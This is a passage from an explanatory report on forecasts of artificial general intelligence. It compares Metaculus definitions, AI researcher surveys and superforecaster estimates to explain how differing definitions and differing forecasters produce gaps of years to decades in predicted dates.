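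1. It passes a Turing test at the level of a particular prize competition.
2. It scores at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
3. It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, after seeing fewer than ten such exams.
4. It learns to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

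This is also a minimum rule, since the system has to pass every test, but there are only four tests. A machine could pass all four and still be unable to do most office jobs.

The two dates are at least 22 years apart, and the true gap is wider because the institute's date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. With an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The median expert gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's forecast.

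The definitions are obviously different, but so are the forecasters. Other comparisons give some idea of how much each matters:

| What differs | Forecasts compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, on the same site | Metaculus: weakly general AI (2027), general AI (2030) | 3 years |
| Definition, in the same survey | AI researchers: every task (2047), every occupation (2116) | 69 years |
| Type of forecaster, in the same survey | Experts (2050), superforecasters (2047) | 3 years |
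| Forecasters and year of forecast, same definition | 25% chance: superforecasters in 2022 (2048), Metaculus in 2026 (2028) | 20 years |

Metaculus's stronger definition requires a robotics task and a two-hour conversation in which judges try hard to expose the machine, according to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. These and other added requirements move the median forecast by only about three years, so people who expect the weaker system soon also expect the stronger one fairly soon.

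The second row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues. They asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that automating all labour also requires economic deployment. But according to AI Impacts, the question was whether machines *could be built* to do the work. Participants may have thought about adoption anyway, or pictured particular jobs that seemed hard to automate. Either way, wording can produce a gap of decades even when the second definition is no harder to meet than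 the first.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends combining the two sets of answers and reporting a range. This gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The last row is the best evidence that forecasts depend on who makes them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, describes a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI, as Metaculus defines it, by 2048. By 2026, Metaculus's forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028 on the stronger version of the definition. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. However, the 2022 survey predates ChatGPT's release, and many people have brought their dates forward since. Metaculus's own medians also move quickly. In July 2026 they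 were August 2028 for the weaker definition and October 2032 for the stronger.

Experts disagree widely even when they all use the same definition. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in answers across all the panel's questions. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

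These comparisons suggest that different definitions explain at least a few years of the gap between 2027 and 2050, and that different forecasters explain much of the rest. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, while Metaculus's stronger definition includes some, yet its forecast date is two decades earlier. That would be odd if definitions explained the whole gap, although performing at the 90th percentile in every office job is much harder than passing a short list of tests. Separating the two causes properly would require asking the same people about both definitions at the same time.
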